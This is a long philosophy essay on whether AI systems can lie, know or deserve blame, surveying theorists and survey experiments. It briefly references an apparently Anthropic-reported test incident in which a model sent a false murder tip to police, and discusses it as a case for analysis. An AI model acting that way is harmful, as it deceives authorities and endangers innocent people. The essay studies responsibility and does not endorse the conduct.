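Watson argued in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) that people hold one another responsible in more than one sense, and David Shoemaker later distinguished three. Suppose a landlord evicts a seriously ill tenant. The eviction is *attributable* to him if it expresses what he cares about, in which case we may think him callous. He is *answerable* for it if we can sensibly ask what he thought justified it, and he can defend his judgement or revise it. He is *accountable* for it if the tenant's anger at him is fitting and she may demand that he make amends. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires a capacity for regard, which includes being able to appreciate how things are for other people. A psychopath who lacks this capacity might therefore be cruel without being accountable for it.

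In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard uses contemporary accounts like these to ask how we can and cannot hold machines responsible. Constantinescu and colleagues report that he also requires a moral agent to act intentionally and for moral reasons. The false tip shows why it helps to separate the three senses, since a machine could meet the requirements of one sense but not another.

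The tip might be attributable to the model if it expressed one of the model's lasting traits. Anthropic found a common tendency, persistence, in most of the incidents it reported, and all runs of a model use the same parameters. But a lasting tendency is not enough, since a car that always pulls to the left has one and nobody judges its character. To express what a model cares about, a tendency would at least have to guide the model in many kinds of situation, even when it conflicts with the model's other aims.

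Present models are poor candidates for answerability, because the reasons they give are often not the ones that produced their behaviour. A model that reported its reasons reliably, and changed its judgement when someone showed it a mistake, would be a much better candidate, even if it felt nothing. Accountability is harder to achieve because it requires regard for other people. If that regard requires feeling something on their behalf, a machine without feelings can't be accountable, however well it explains itself.

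### Does blame require a being that can feel?

The American philosopher Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, begins with two abilities that he considers necessary and together sufficient for moral agency. One is free choice, which a man lacks if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The other is knowing right from wrong, which requires having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. For example, a moral agent must see that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

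Himma points out that none of this mentions consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that each ability requires it. He also argues that praise and censure make sense only for a being that can experience states such as pride and shame. Whether he is right depends partly on what censure is for. People denounce dead tyrants, who can't feel ashamed, to condemn what they did and to tell the victims that it mattered. Himma could answer that the tyrants were able to feel shame when they acted. The example would then show that censure can have a point without causing shame, but not that it would make sense for something that could never feel shame.

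In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies. A *zombie* in this sense is an imaginary physical duplicate of a human being that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. A *moral zombie* would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, but would feel neither sympathy nor guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the things they do, such as choosing whom to hire. She argues that neither can be a moral agent without *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

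The first main part of her argument is about understanding. Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, and moves when you tell it that this hurts. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason you gave. The second part is about caring. In something that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She argues that a being that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

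Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit the software of 2021 better than today's. She says you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently. That is true of a program that screens job applications, but people can now change what a language model does by typing a reason, without altering its parameters. The model may not feel the force of the reason, but Véliz's case then has to depend on that lack of feeling rather than on how the model behaves.

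Semler answers the argument about understanding by distinguishing two ways of having the concept of pain. A machine without experiences would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that it is wrong to cause it without good reason. People often understand harms they have not suffered. For example, we know it is wrong to torment an octopus, though we can't imagine how an octopus feels. Having been sad also isn't enough, by itself, to understand depression.

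These examples show that we can understand a harm we haven't felt, but not that a being could understand harm without ever having felt anything. Similarly, we can live without any particular food, but it doesn't follow that we can live without food. Véliz says that some sense of pleasure and pain is enough. Semler admits that the people in the examples are all conscious, but asks why having felt one kind of pain should help anyone understand so many other kinds of harm. Véliz could reply that it teaches us what it is for something to be bad *for* someone, but she would then have to show that nobody could learn this from what others say.

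The argument about caring is weaker. Semler describes an agent that believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason. If wanting is a state that leads an agent to pursue something, the agent doesn't have to feel anything. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move us to act without passions. But Hume thought that some passions are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, so his theory doesn't obviously require strong feelings. The dispute is over whether a state with no feeling at all could also move an agent to act.

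Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack moral emotions such as guilt. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor self-control. The example also doesn't fit the claim about sentience very well, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. If they fail to appreciate morality, they must lack something other than sentience.

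Véliz's practical worry is that blaming algorithms would let off the people who build and use them. That would be a bad result, but it wouldn't show that the algorithms are not to blame. Responsibility also "is not to be cut up, like a pie", as Constantinescu and colleagues put it, quoting the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. Two people who plan a burglary together don't each get half the blame. Likewise, if a model were responsible for what it did, Anthropic would be no less responsible for testing it.

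Tollon questions another argument that moral agency requires sentience. On what he calls the Organic View, only a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong, can be a moral agent. On this view, machines can't be wronged because they feel nothing, and so they can't do wrong either. Tollon argues that the view fails to show that machines can't be moral patients, and that a moral agent need not be one anyway. The second reply seems at least partly right, because being wronged doesn't require the ability to do wrong. Babies, for example, can be wronged before they are able to do wrong. The reverse may also be possible, in which case we might blame a machine even though switching it off wouldn't wrong it.

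But Véliz doesn't use this premise. She holds that machines can't be moral agents because they don't understand or care, whether or not anyone could wrong them. Tollon objects to theories that require inner experience on the grounds that we can't observe other people's experiences either, and proposes to define moral agency by what a system does. This objection has the same weakness as Turing's reply to Jefferson, since our difficulty in finding out whether others feel anything doesn't show that feeling is unnecessary. Tollon also holds that a machine can be responsible whether or not we can punish it, whereas Véliz says that locking up a robot that values nothing would be only for show. They could both be right, because a being may deserve blame even when no punishment would affect it.

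### Freedom and machines

Johnson, in *Computer systems*, argues that computers can't be moral agents because they lack intentions that come from freedom. She sets out five conditions for an action of the kind that we can judge morally:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act, which together give it a reason.
2. An outward, physical event takes place.
3. The mental states cause that event and direct it towards some result.
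4. The event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. Changes inside a computer can produce a message, and the message can hurt somebody. But she denies that computers have mental states. Even if we could describe them as having some, she says, they would have no "intendings to act". She argues that these arise from an agent's freedom, whereas a computer behaves from necessity once people have made it and put it to work.

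If this is right, no computer will ever be a moral agent, however capable. But if "from necessity" refers only to determinism, it may apply to human beings too, and compatibilists would need some other reason to exclude computers. If Johnson means a different kind of freedom, Johnson needs to explain what it is and why a machine couldn't have it.

Johnson's positive view doesn't depend on this. She thinks computers are part of morality in a way that rocks are not, because people build their own aims into computers. She therefore thinks we should evaluate the designer, the machine and the user together. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was both designer and user.

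List argues that an AI system could have free will, which he defines by three conditions. The system must be an *intentional agent*, which pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities* to choose from. And it must have *causal control*, meaning that its intentions make the difference to what it does. When you raise your hand to vote, your intention makes the difference if you would not have raised your hand without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of your neurons is too specific to make the difference, because you would still have raised your hand if a few of them had fired differently.

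List argues that a program running on a deterministic computer may have alternatives, depending on the level at which we describe it. Given the state of every circuit, only one next step is possible. Given only what the system believes, wants and can do, several courses of action may be open to it, and he thinks this is the level that matters for choice. Someone could object that if we know only that there is a coin under a cup, it could be heads or tails, but the coin isn't free to be either. List would reply that no explanation requires us to describe a coin as choosing, whereas we can't explain why people vote or buy things without assuming that they choose between options.

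He therefore denies free will to a chess computer, because we can explain its moves more simply as the output of a fixed rule. He would grant it to a system so complex that no such explanation was practical. One awkward result is that engineers might take away a machine's free will just by learning to explain the machine better. List can avoid this by treating a successful explanation in terms of choices as *evidence* that a system makes choices, and not as what makes it true, but he would then need to say what does make it true.

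List thinks moral responsibility requires more than free will. Animals may have free will, but they can't think about right and wrong. He also doesn't think free will requires consciousness. So if Claude Haiku 4.5 had alternatives and its intentions controlled what it did, it could have sent the false tip freely, in his sense, without being to blame for it.

### Keshet's argument, premise by premise

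The most direct argument against responsible language models is Keshet's. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To bear commitments, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that ability, so they lack free will.
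5. So transformer-based systems are not fitting subjects of moral responsibility.

The argument is valid, and it would be valid without the premise about free will, since the conclusion follows from the other three.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The comparison shows that responsibility requires agency, but not that it requires a commitment to what one did. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is responsible, even though she has no commitment to hurting anyone. Keshet could say that the driver is still *able* to make commitments and to answer for what she does. The premise is plausible if it requires only that ability.

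The second premise raises the question of what "intrinsic" means. Keshet first describes intrinsic intentionality as aboutness that doesn't depend on outside interpretation. He then adds a separate requirement, that the state must have meaning *for the subject* that has it. The Othello model's internal record of the board is some evidence that it met the first requirement, but leaves open whether the board meant anything to the model.

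The definition doesn't by itself assume the conclusion, because Keshet still has to show that language models lack such states, and he allows that physical processes could produce them. But the definition makes it hard to see what could count as evidence that a model has them. If someone points to the model's behaviour, or to how its internal states guide that behaviour, Keshet can reply that these states mean nothing to the model. He tells functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough. Most functionalists would agree, since they care about what happens in between. Without an independent test for when a state has meaning for a subject, someone who already thinks the model is a subject has no reason to accept the fourth premise.

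Keshet also describes free will in two ways. When he sets out his concepts, he calls it a capacity to determine one's actions in a way "not reducible to external causation alone", and mentions the existentialist idea of rising above one's given conditions. When he defends the third premise, he says that it consists in acting for reasons, controlling one's actions and regarding them as one's own, and doesn't require indeterminism. The two descriptions are consistent if the first means only that external causes work through the agent's own reasons, but they conflict if it means that the agent can escape those causes altogether. Keshet says that his view is compatible with compatibilism, so he seems to need the weaker reading. On that reading, it isn't enough to say, as he does, that "statistical correlations" govern what a model does, because a statistical process might also respond to reasons,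 and we would have to test whether it does.

His case for the fourth premise relies partly on how models learn. He says that they learn to predict the next word of human text, always starting from the real previous words and never from their own output, and that "sampling is not used during training". This is a fair description of pretraining, but it is false of reinforcement learning, where the outputs that get scored are ones the model has itself sampled. In a simple version, the resulting adjustment to the parameters is proportional to

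(R − b) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is an output the model has just sampled, p(y) is the probability the model gave it, R is its score, and b is the average score of similar attempts. ∇ log p(y) is the direction of parameter change that raises log p(y) fastest. Suppose a model writes a program that passes its tests and scores 1, and similar attempts average 0.4. R − b is then 0.6, so the algorithm makes that program more likely. If the program had failed and scored 0, R − b would have been −0.4, and the algorithm would have made it less likely.

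Keshet says that his argument also covers reasoning models, but the methods he describes, such as generating several answers and choosing the most common, are applied after training, whereas developers now commonly use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. His claim that the training objective doesn't encode truth also fails for a model that is rewarded for correct answers. This removes one of Keshet's reasons for saying that no model regards its outputs as its own. It doesn't show that any model does, since trial and error can shape a system that has no view of itself.

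He also says that producing an output involves no self-reference. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests this is too strong, because the model's answer about whether it had meant the word drew on something about its own past state. This still falls far short of owning an action.

Keshet is more convincing when he points out that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, and treat neither view as binding. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind them of what they said and hold them to it. We can do this with a language model only within a single conversation, or if it has kept notes. This is a good reason to doubt that present models can bear commitments, but it doesn't show that a transformer-based system with a lasting memory never could.

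### Which machines do the theories exclude?

The table shows which machines each account rules out, whether or not its argument succeeds.

| Account | What a machine would need | Which machines it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Mental states, and intentions that arise from freedom | All computers |
| Himma and Véliz | Consciousness, or the capacity to feel | Every machine that doesn't have it |
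| Shoemaker, on accountability | Regard for other people | Present ones, and all machines if regard requires feelings that no machine could have |
| Constantinescu and colleagues | Causation, freedom, knowledge and moral deliberation | Present ones and those of the near future |
| Keshet | Intrinsic intentionality and ownership of its actions | Transformer-based systems |
| Fischer and Ravizza | A way of deciding that responds to moral reasons and is its own | Probably present ones |
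| Semler | Intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding | None in principle, though simple chatbots fail |
| Tollon | The right functions | None in principle, and perhaps not even some present ones |

The table omits List because his three conditions are for free will, and responsibility also requires moral thought. His conditions don't rule out machines in general, or even every existing machine.

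Himma's and Véliz's views exclude all machines only if we add that no machine can be conscious. Véliz suggests that only beings with biological bodies may be able to feel, but doesn't claim to have proved it. If she is wrong, a machine could meet her requirement and still be what Ziff would have called a mere mechanism. Even if she is right, her conclusion about machines depends on a fact about what produces feeling, which we can't learn by analysing the concept of responsibility.

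Strawson's account can be read as supporting or opposing machine responsibility. If responsibility depends only on how people treat one another, no machine is ruled out. If blame has to reach someone who can understand it and change as a result, present AI agents are poor candidates. Aristotle thought that ignorance fully excuses a person only if he regrets what he did when he finds out. The run that wrote the false tip had ended by the time Anthropic found it, so there was no longer an agent that could find out what it had done.

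## Do ordinary people's judgements support the philosophers' analyses?

Philosophers who analyse everyday concepts depend on claims about what most people would say. Most people would say that a man lied when he told his creditor that his account was empty, even though, unknown to him, it was. Most would blame Jones for the bank robbery, although he couldn't have avoided it. Such claims often begin as one philosopher's guess about what other people think. In 2007, for example, Robert Sparrow wrote that "we typically baulk" at the idea that machines could be morally responsible.

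Experimental philosophers check these guesses by giving people a short story, or *vignette*, and asking them about it. The answers can show whether people use "lie" and "blame" as the analyses predict, though Turing was right that a poll can't settle whether machines think.

### The robot receptionist

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) told 333 people in the United States about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half the versions the manager had just gone out, so Ken's statement was true, though he didn't know it.

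When the statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was true, 75 per cent said so of the human and 64 per cent of the robot, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In every version, about three-quarters or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, and participants blamed the robot as much as the human.

Most people thought Ken could lie by saying something true, which supports defining lying in terms of what the speaker believes. Surveys also asked about statements that can't fool anyone, like the testimony of the witness whom the courtroom had just watched on film. More surprisingly, according to Kneer, most people call such statements lies and also say that the speaker intends to deceive.

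The story described what Ken knew and thought, so participants did not have to work out whether the robot had beliefs. Their answers are therefore evidence about whether the concept of lying allows a robot to lie, not about whether any existing robot does. They count against Ziff, who thought that robots could not literally apologise. If "the robot lied" were a contradiction like "the bachelor is married", we would expect more than 8 per cent of people to resist it. Ziff could reply that people go along with stories, and would also say that the wolf lied to Little Red Riding Hood. But they would say so because the wolf in the story talks and schemes, which suggests that they judge whether something can lie by what it can do rather than what it is made of.

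### Jarvis and the groundwater

The best-known experiment on blame is in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Each of the 513 American participants read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. Participants then rated Jarvis on scales from 1 to 7.

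Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a company, an employee or a robot. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. But after allowing for the other factors, the type of agent accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in blame, and Jarvis's knowledge for about 22 per cent.

This suggests that participants meant more than causal responsibility, which is all people mean when they blame the weather for a late train. The fertiliser did the same damage whether or not Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants seem to have applied Aristotle's knowledge condition to the robot much as they did to the employee.

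Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame a human more for a worse result. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for the harm. That would be a neat response to a responsibility gap, but the evidence is thin, since the difference was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger and not significant when it didn't.

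It also failed to reappear in a second experiment by Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, where the outcome made no significant difference to how much people blamed the robot. In this version, 347 Americans read about one of three robots, all of them aware of a 20 per cent chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater:

- The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health".
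- A more advanced one had those concepts too, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking.
- The most advanced also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for instance, by associating it with a low battery.

Participants were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. Their judgement about knowledge is sensible, since it is hard to know that you are endangering people's health without understanding what health is. But they thought its action was about as wrong as the others'. Adding the quasi-emotions made no significant difference to blame.

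That last result counts against the view that the everyday concept of blame requires a being that can feel. It isn't decisive, because participants may not have counted a reaction to a low battery as a feeling, or may have imagined that the second robot already had feelings. But in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, Noh (2025) similarly concludes from a meta-analysis of psychological experiments that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents even when they don't think the systems are conscious or have free will. Véliz could accept this and say that people are overlooking something that makes blame fitting, but it would be hard for her to claim that she was describing how they use the word.

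Véliz also worried that blaming machines would let the people behind them escape blame. Kneer and Stuart asked about the farming company as well, and participants thought relying on a more advanced robot was less reckless and less wrong. They also seemed to blame the company less, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Noh reports that when people hold an AI system responsible, they hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible too.

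### Eight kinds of responsibility

A single question about blame may miss distinctions that people make. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight notions of responsibility in two studies of about 200 Americans each. They used real bail cases from a Florida county, where a program called COMPAS had estimated each defendant's risk of reoffending. Every participant read eight cases, four with an AI program and four with a human judge. In the first study the program or judge advised another judge, and in the second the program or judge made the bail decision. Participants then rated their agreement, from −3 to 3, with statements such as "the AI program should be blamed".

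Participants assigned similar levels of causal responsibility, blame and liability to the programs and the humans. They were more inclined to say that a human had the task, the authority, the necessary skills and an obligation to see the job done, with ratings about a fifth of a point or more above those for programs. They also praised the humans more.

The phrase "similar levels of blame" can mislead, because participants were mostly reluctant to blame anyone. They agreed less with the statements about blame and compensation than with any others, including those about causing the outcome, for which average agreement was close to neutral. They agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it did, and they expected this of a program that decided by itself as much as of a judge. They may have wanted the court to be able to explain why a defendant was in jail, without thinking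 that the program was answerable in Shoemaker's sense.

People also don't always treat machines and humans alike. In studies by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Stuart and Kneer review, people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several, but blamed the human more for making the sacrifice. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) found that people blamed robot advisers more than human ones, especially for recommending inaction, where the average ratings were 5.26 for robots and 3.39 for humans. People may expect machines to follow different rules, or may be less willing to make excuses for them.

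### Harmful and helpful side effects

In 2003, Joshua Knobe gave 78 people one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much money as he can, and the programme goes ahead. Of those who read this story, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and 77 per cent of those who read it said he did *not* help the environment intentionally. His attitude seems to be the same in both stories, so people's moral judgement of the side effect appears to influence whether they call it intentional.

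Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment in German with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. The gap was wider, with 90.5 per cent saying the chairman acted intentionally in the harm story and 7.5 per cent saying so in the help story.

These survey results are a problem for Anscombe's analysis. She denied that her man who pumps poisoned water into a house poisons anyone intentionally. The chairman cares as little about the harm as that man does, and most of the people surveyed would probably disagree with her about him. The results are less of a problem for Bratman, who allowed that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it. By his test, the chairman doesn't *intend* the harm because it plays no part in his plan.

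Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how the concept of intentional action works. Others think people attribute further attitudes to the chairman, or that they are making a mistake. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the answers about harm to emotion and the answers about help to people's sense of what is statistically normal, while *Cold Side-Effect Effect* denies in its full title that emotion explains the influence of morality. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that there is a single explanation, because some people don't show the effect at all and its strength varies with gender, migration background and whether someone is a manager.

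*The Group Knobe Effect* reports that people make the same distinction when they judge groups. The evidence on machines is less clear. *You Did That on Purpose!* found the effect for a human and an android, but not for a less human-like humanoid robot. No analysis of intentional action makes it depend on how lifelike the agent's face is. However, finding the effect for one robot and not the other doesn't by itself show that people judge the two differently, so we need more studies before we can conclude much from this.

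If the effect extends to systems with no body, people might call Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip to the police intentional because giving it was bad, and not because of their beliefs about the model's aims. A survey about whether the tip was intentional would then partly measure how much people disapproved of it.

### What do people mean by their answers?

The simplest reading is that people mean it literally when they say that a machine "lied", "knew" or "deserves blame". But they might be speaking figuratively, as we do when we say that a car doesn't want to start. Stuart and Kneer tested this by showing participants four sentences on one screen: that Jarvis knew it would pollute the groundwater, that it "knew" this (in quotation marks), that it had information about it, and that it was aware of it. If people had meant "knew" figuratively, they should have preferred the more cautious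 wordings for the robot, but they did not prefer them more for the robot than for the human or the company.

This test isn't very strong. Participants rated each sentence separately, so someone speaking figuratively could agree with all four, and half the participants had just read the words "Jarvis knows this". Better evidence comes from an experiment by John Voiklis and colleagues, who asked people to justify their judgements. Participants explained their blame of robots and humans in the same terms, by referring to the agent's thoughts, intentions and ability to choose. However, Jaime Banks found that although people credited robots and humans with the same mental states in standard psychological tests, about 60 per cent said no when she asked outright whether a particular robot had a mind. Similarly, *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports that people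 gave AI assistants a share of the responsibility while strongly regarding them as tools.

People could also mean what they say and be wrong. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people correctly notice that a robot pursues goals, adopt Dennett's intentional stance to make sense of it, and then go too far by crediting it with real knowledge and blaming it. If people were just speaking carelessly, they should switch to milder words when offered them. They didn't, so Stuart and Kneer favour the view that people sincerely believe the robot has knowledge. But people who were right about the robot's knowledge wouldn't switch either, so even if the experiment rules out carelessness, it can't show whether people are mistaken.

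Evidence that irrelevant things influence people's answers is more damaging. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that less than five minutes of video presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them, although the models themselves were no different. In *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019), observers attributed more agency, and somewhat more responsibility, to a robot when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than when it seemed unable to do the task. Lack of effort would be a good reason to judge a person differently, but someone may only have programmed the robot to look half-hearted.

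Finally, the questions may push people into an answer. "Did Ken lie?" allowed only yes or no. The scales for blame did include "no blame at all", but in the first groundwater experiment participants had nobody else to rate. But some results suggest that people don't just agree with whatever a researcher puts to them. Kneer mentions a study in which people accepted that a painting by an AI system was art but would not say that the system had made it intentionally. Average ratings also don't show how many people reject the whole idea of blaming a machine. Malle and colleagues found that roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents, so a large minority were not.

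People may respond differently again when they meet a robot. *people may punish not blame robots* (2021) reports two experiments with online videos of a robot admitting that it had done wrong, and a third in a laboratory. The online experiments suggested that people might punish the robot, but participants in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it. If blame is partly a way of treating someone, as Strawson thought, online ratings are a poor substitute for observing how people treat a robot in person.

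The literal reading is most convincing for lying, where people gave the same answer for both Kens and the story supplied the beliefs that the definition requires. Answers about blame vary so much with the scenario and setting that no single reading is likely to cover them all.

These studies also tested a narrow range of people. The experiments on Ken, Jarvis and the bail cases all took place in the United States. The participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which uses a story about a hacked bank account, were all British or American and spoke English as their first language. Researchers have tested the Knobe effect on a much wider range of people. Speakers of a language with one word for blaming the weather and another for blaming a person might judge machines differently.

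### Should trained judgement count for more?

Some philosophers reply that untrained people's judgements don't matter much. We don't ask passers-by whether a mole is cancerous, and someone who spends a minute on an online survey may miss a detail that a philosopher would notice. This reply, called the *expertise defence*, assumes that training makes philosophers' verdicts about cases more reliable, an assumption that researchers can test.

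In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles, including versions of the trolley problem, to professional philosophers and to other people, and varied the order of the cases. The order shouldn't affect whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley, but it affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. In a later study, the effect persisted even when they asked philosophers to take their time and reflect. Stuart and Kneer found no significant link between training in philosophy and people's answers about Jarvis. That is weaker evidence, because they used a very strict threshold for significance and few people in an online sample are likely to have had much training.

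Defenders can say that judgements about trolleys are moral judgements, and that philosophers may do better at judging whether someone lied or knew something. That may be true, but we would need evidence. Doctors learn from biopsies when they have misjudged a mole, but philosophers get no such correction when they misjudge an invented case. Trained philosophers also disagree about machines. Véliz and Semler have both thought hard about moral agency, so deferring to experts would not tell us which of them to believe.

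A more modest defence is that philosophers are better at working out what a verdict commits us to. For example, they may notice that a story simply tells us that the robot knows something. Philosophers do have this skill, but it produces arguments that other people can check, so nobody has to take the philosopher's verdict on trust.

Training may also change what philosophers mean by a word. If they use "blame" only for a response to ill will, Sparrow may be right that philosophers are reluctant to blame machines, but he would then be describing a narrower concept than the one most participants used when they blamed Jarvis.

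## What can conceptual analysis not show?

Suppose philosophers and survey respondents all came to use "blame" in the same way. There are several well-known arguments that, even then, nobody would ever find a definition that fits every case they could think of, or that such a definition would tell us less about machines than we might hope. Defenders of conceptual analysis have answered these arguments, but some of their answers also reduce what we can expect from analysis.

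### Can a correct analysis tell us anything new?

A brother is a male sibling. If this analysis is correct, "brother" and "male sibling" express the same concept, so we should be able to swap one for the other without changing what we have said. But the swap gives us "a brother is a brother", which tells us nothing. Any analysis therefore seems to be uninformative if its two halves express the same concept, and incorrect if they don't. C. H. Langford, who found this puzzle in the work of the English philosopher G. E. Moore, named it the *paradox of analysis* in 1942.

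One way out is to distinguish being able to use a concept from being able to say what guides our use of it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule, and they learn something when a linguist states it. Similarly, people had long been able to tell a bomber who means to kill children from one who merely expects to kill them. Bratman then explained the difference by what each pilot has to plan around. His account of planning was informative enough for him and two computer scientists to outline a program based on it.

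If an analysis only makes explicit what already guides our verdicts, it can't supply a verdict where nothing guides us. For example, nobody learned the word "promise" from speakers who existed in ten thousand copies and would remember nothing the next day, so analyzing how we use the word may not settle whether such a speaker can make a promise.

### Definitions that fail

Many philosophers used to think that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier refuted this in a 1963 paper. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. From this he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone thinks it is knowledge.

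An obvious repair is to require that the belief not rest on a false one. Alvin Goldman then described a driver who sees a real barn in a field, not knowing that the other "barns" in the district are only painted fronts. The driver hasn't inferred anything from a falsehood, but many people deny that he knows he is looking at a barn. Later definitions met further counterexamples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, "cause" and "freedom" also proved much harder to analyse than philosophers had expected.

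Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, think that four decades of failed definitions of knowledge after Gettier count less against conceptual analysis than they seem to. We can tell that Smith, in Gettier's example, doesn't know without having a definition of knowledge, and we use judgments like this to refute proposed definitions. On their view, someone who has a concept can tell whether it applies to a case, given enough information about the case and enough thought. We analyse the concept by going through cases and noticing which features affect whether it applies. This may never produce a complete definition, though Jackson is more hopeful than Chalmers that it will.

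We can make such judgements about machines too. Suppose an AI agent runs tests on a program, sees them pass and reports that the program works. The program does work, but the agent tested last week's copy by mistake. We can say at once that the agent doesn't know that the program works, even if we have no definition of knowledge and aren't sure whether the agent believes anything. If it believes that the program works, that belief is true by luck, and if it has no beliefs, it has no knowledge either.

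The history since Gettier is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that machines can *never* know, act or deserve blame, because philosophers have often been wrong about what a concept requires.

### Quine and the blurred line

"No bachelor is married" seems to be true because of what the words mean, whereas "no bachelor has been to Mars" is true because of how things are. Philosophers call the first sentence *analytic* and the second *synthetic*. Ziff needed "only living things can feel" to be analytic, since otherwise he would have had to examine robots to find out whether they can feel.

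The American philosopher Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had managed to draw a line between analytic sentences and the rest. We might call a sentence analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, such as "no unmarried man is married". But then we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms, and a dictionary only reports that people already use them as synonyms. Perhaps two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning but apply to the same animals, so most true sentences stay true after the swap. The difference shows in a sentence such as "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", which becomes false if we change the last word to "kidney". But Quine thought that we understand this use of "necessarily" only if we already understand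 "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

He also argued that we test our beliefs together rather than one at a time. When an observation surprises us, we can keep any belief we like if we change enough of the others, and "no statement is immune to revision". Ziff's readers could have gone on believing that only living things feel, whatever robots did. They could also have given up that belief after meeting a robot like Putnam's Oscar. It is hard to say whether they would then have changed the meaning of "feel" or learned something about feeling.

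Five years later the Oxford philosophers Grice and Strawson (the Strawson who wrote about resentment) replied that a distinction can be real even if philosophers have explained it badly. If a neighbour says that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, you don't believe him, but if he says that the child is an adult, you don't know what he means. The word "computer" is a clear example of the same distinction. In 1900 it normally meant a person who did calculations for a living. It later came to mean a machine because its meaning changed, not because anyone discovered something new about those people.

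Even if the line between truths of meaning and matters of fact is blurred, there are clear cases on either side. "An intention is an intention to do something" is true because of what the words mean, and whether any AI agent has kept to a plan for a year is a matter of fact. But the premises that people most want to use against machines, such as "only a being that can feel can value anything", seem to lie somewhere between. Someone who relies on one of these has to argue for it, as Véliz does, rather than just say that it is true by definition.

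### What water turned out to be

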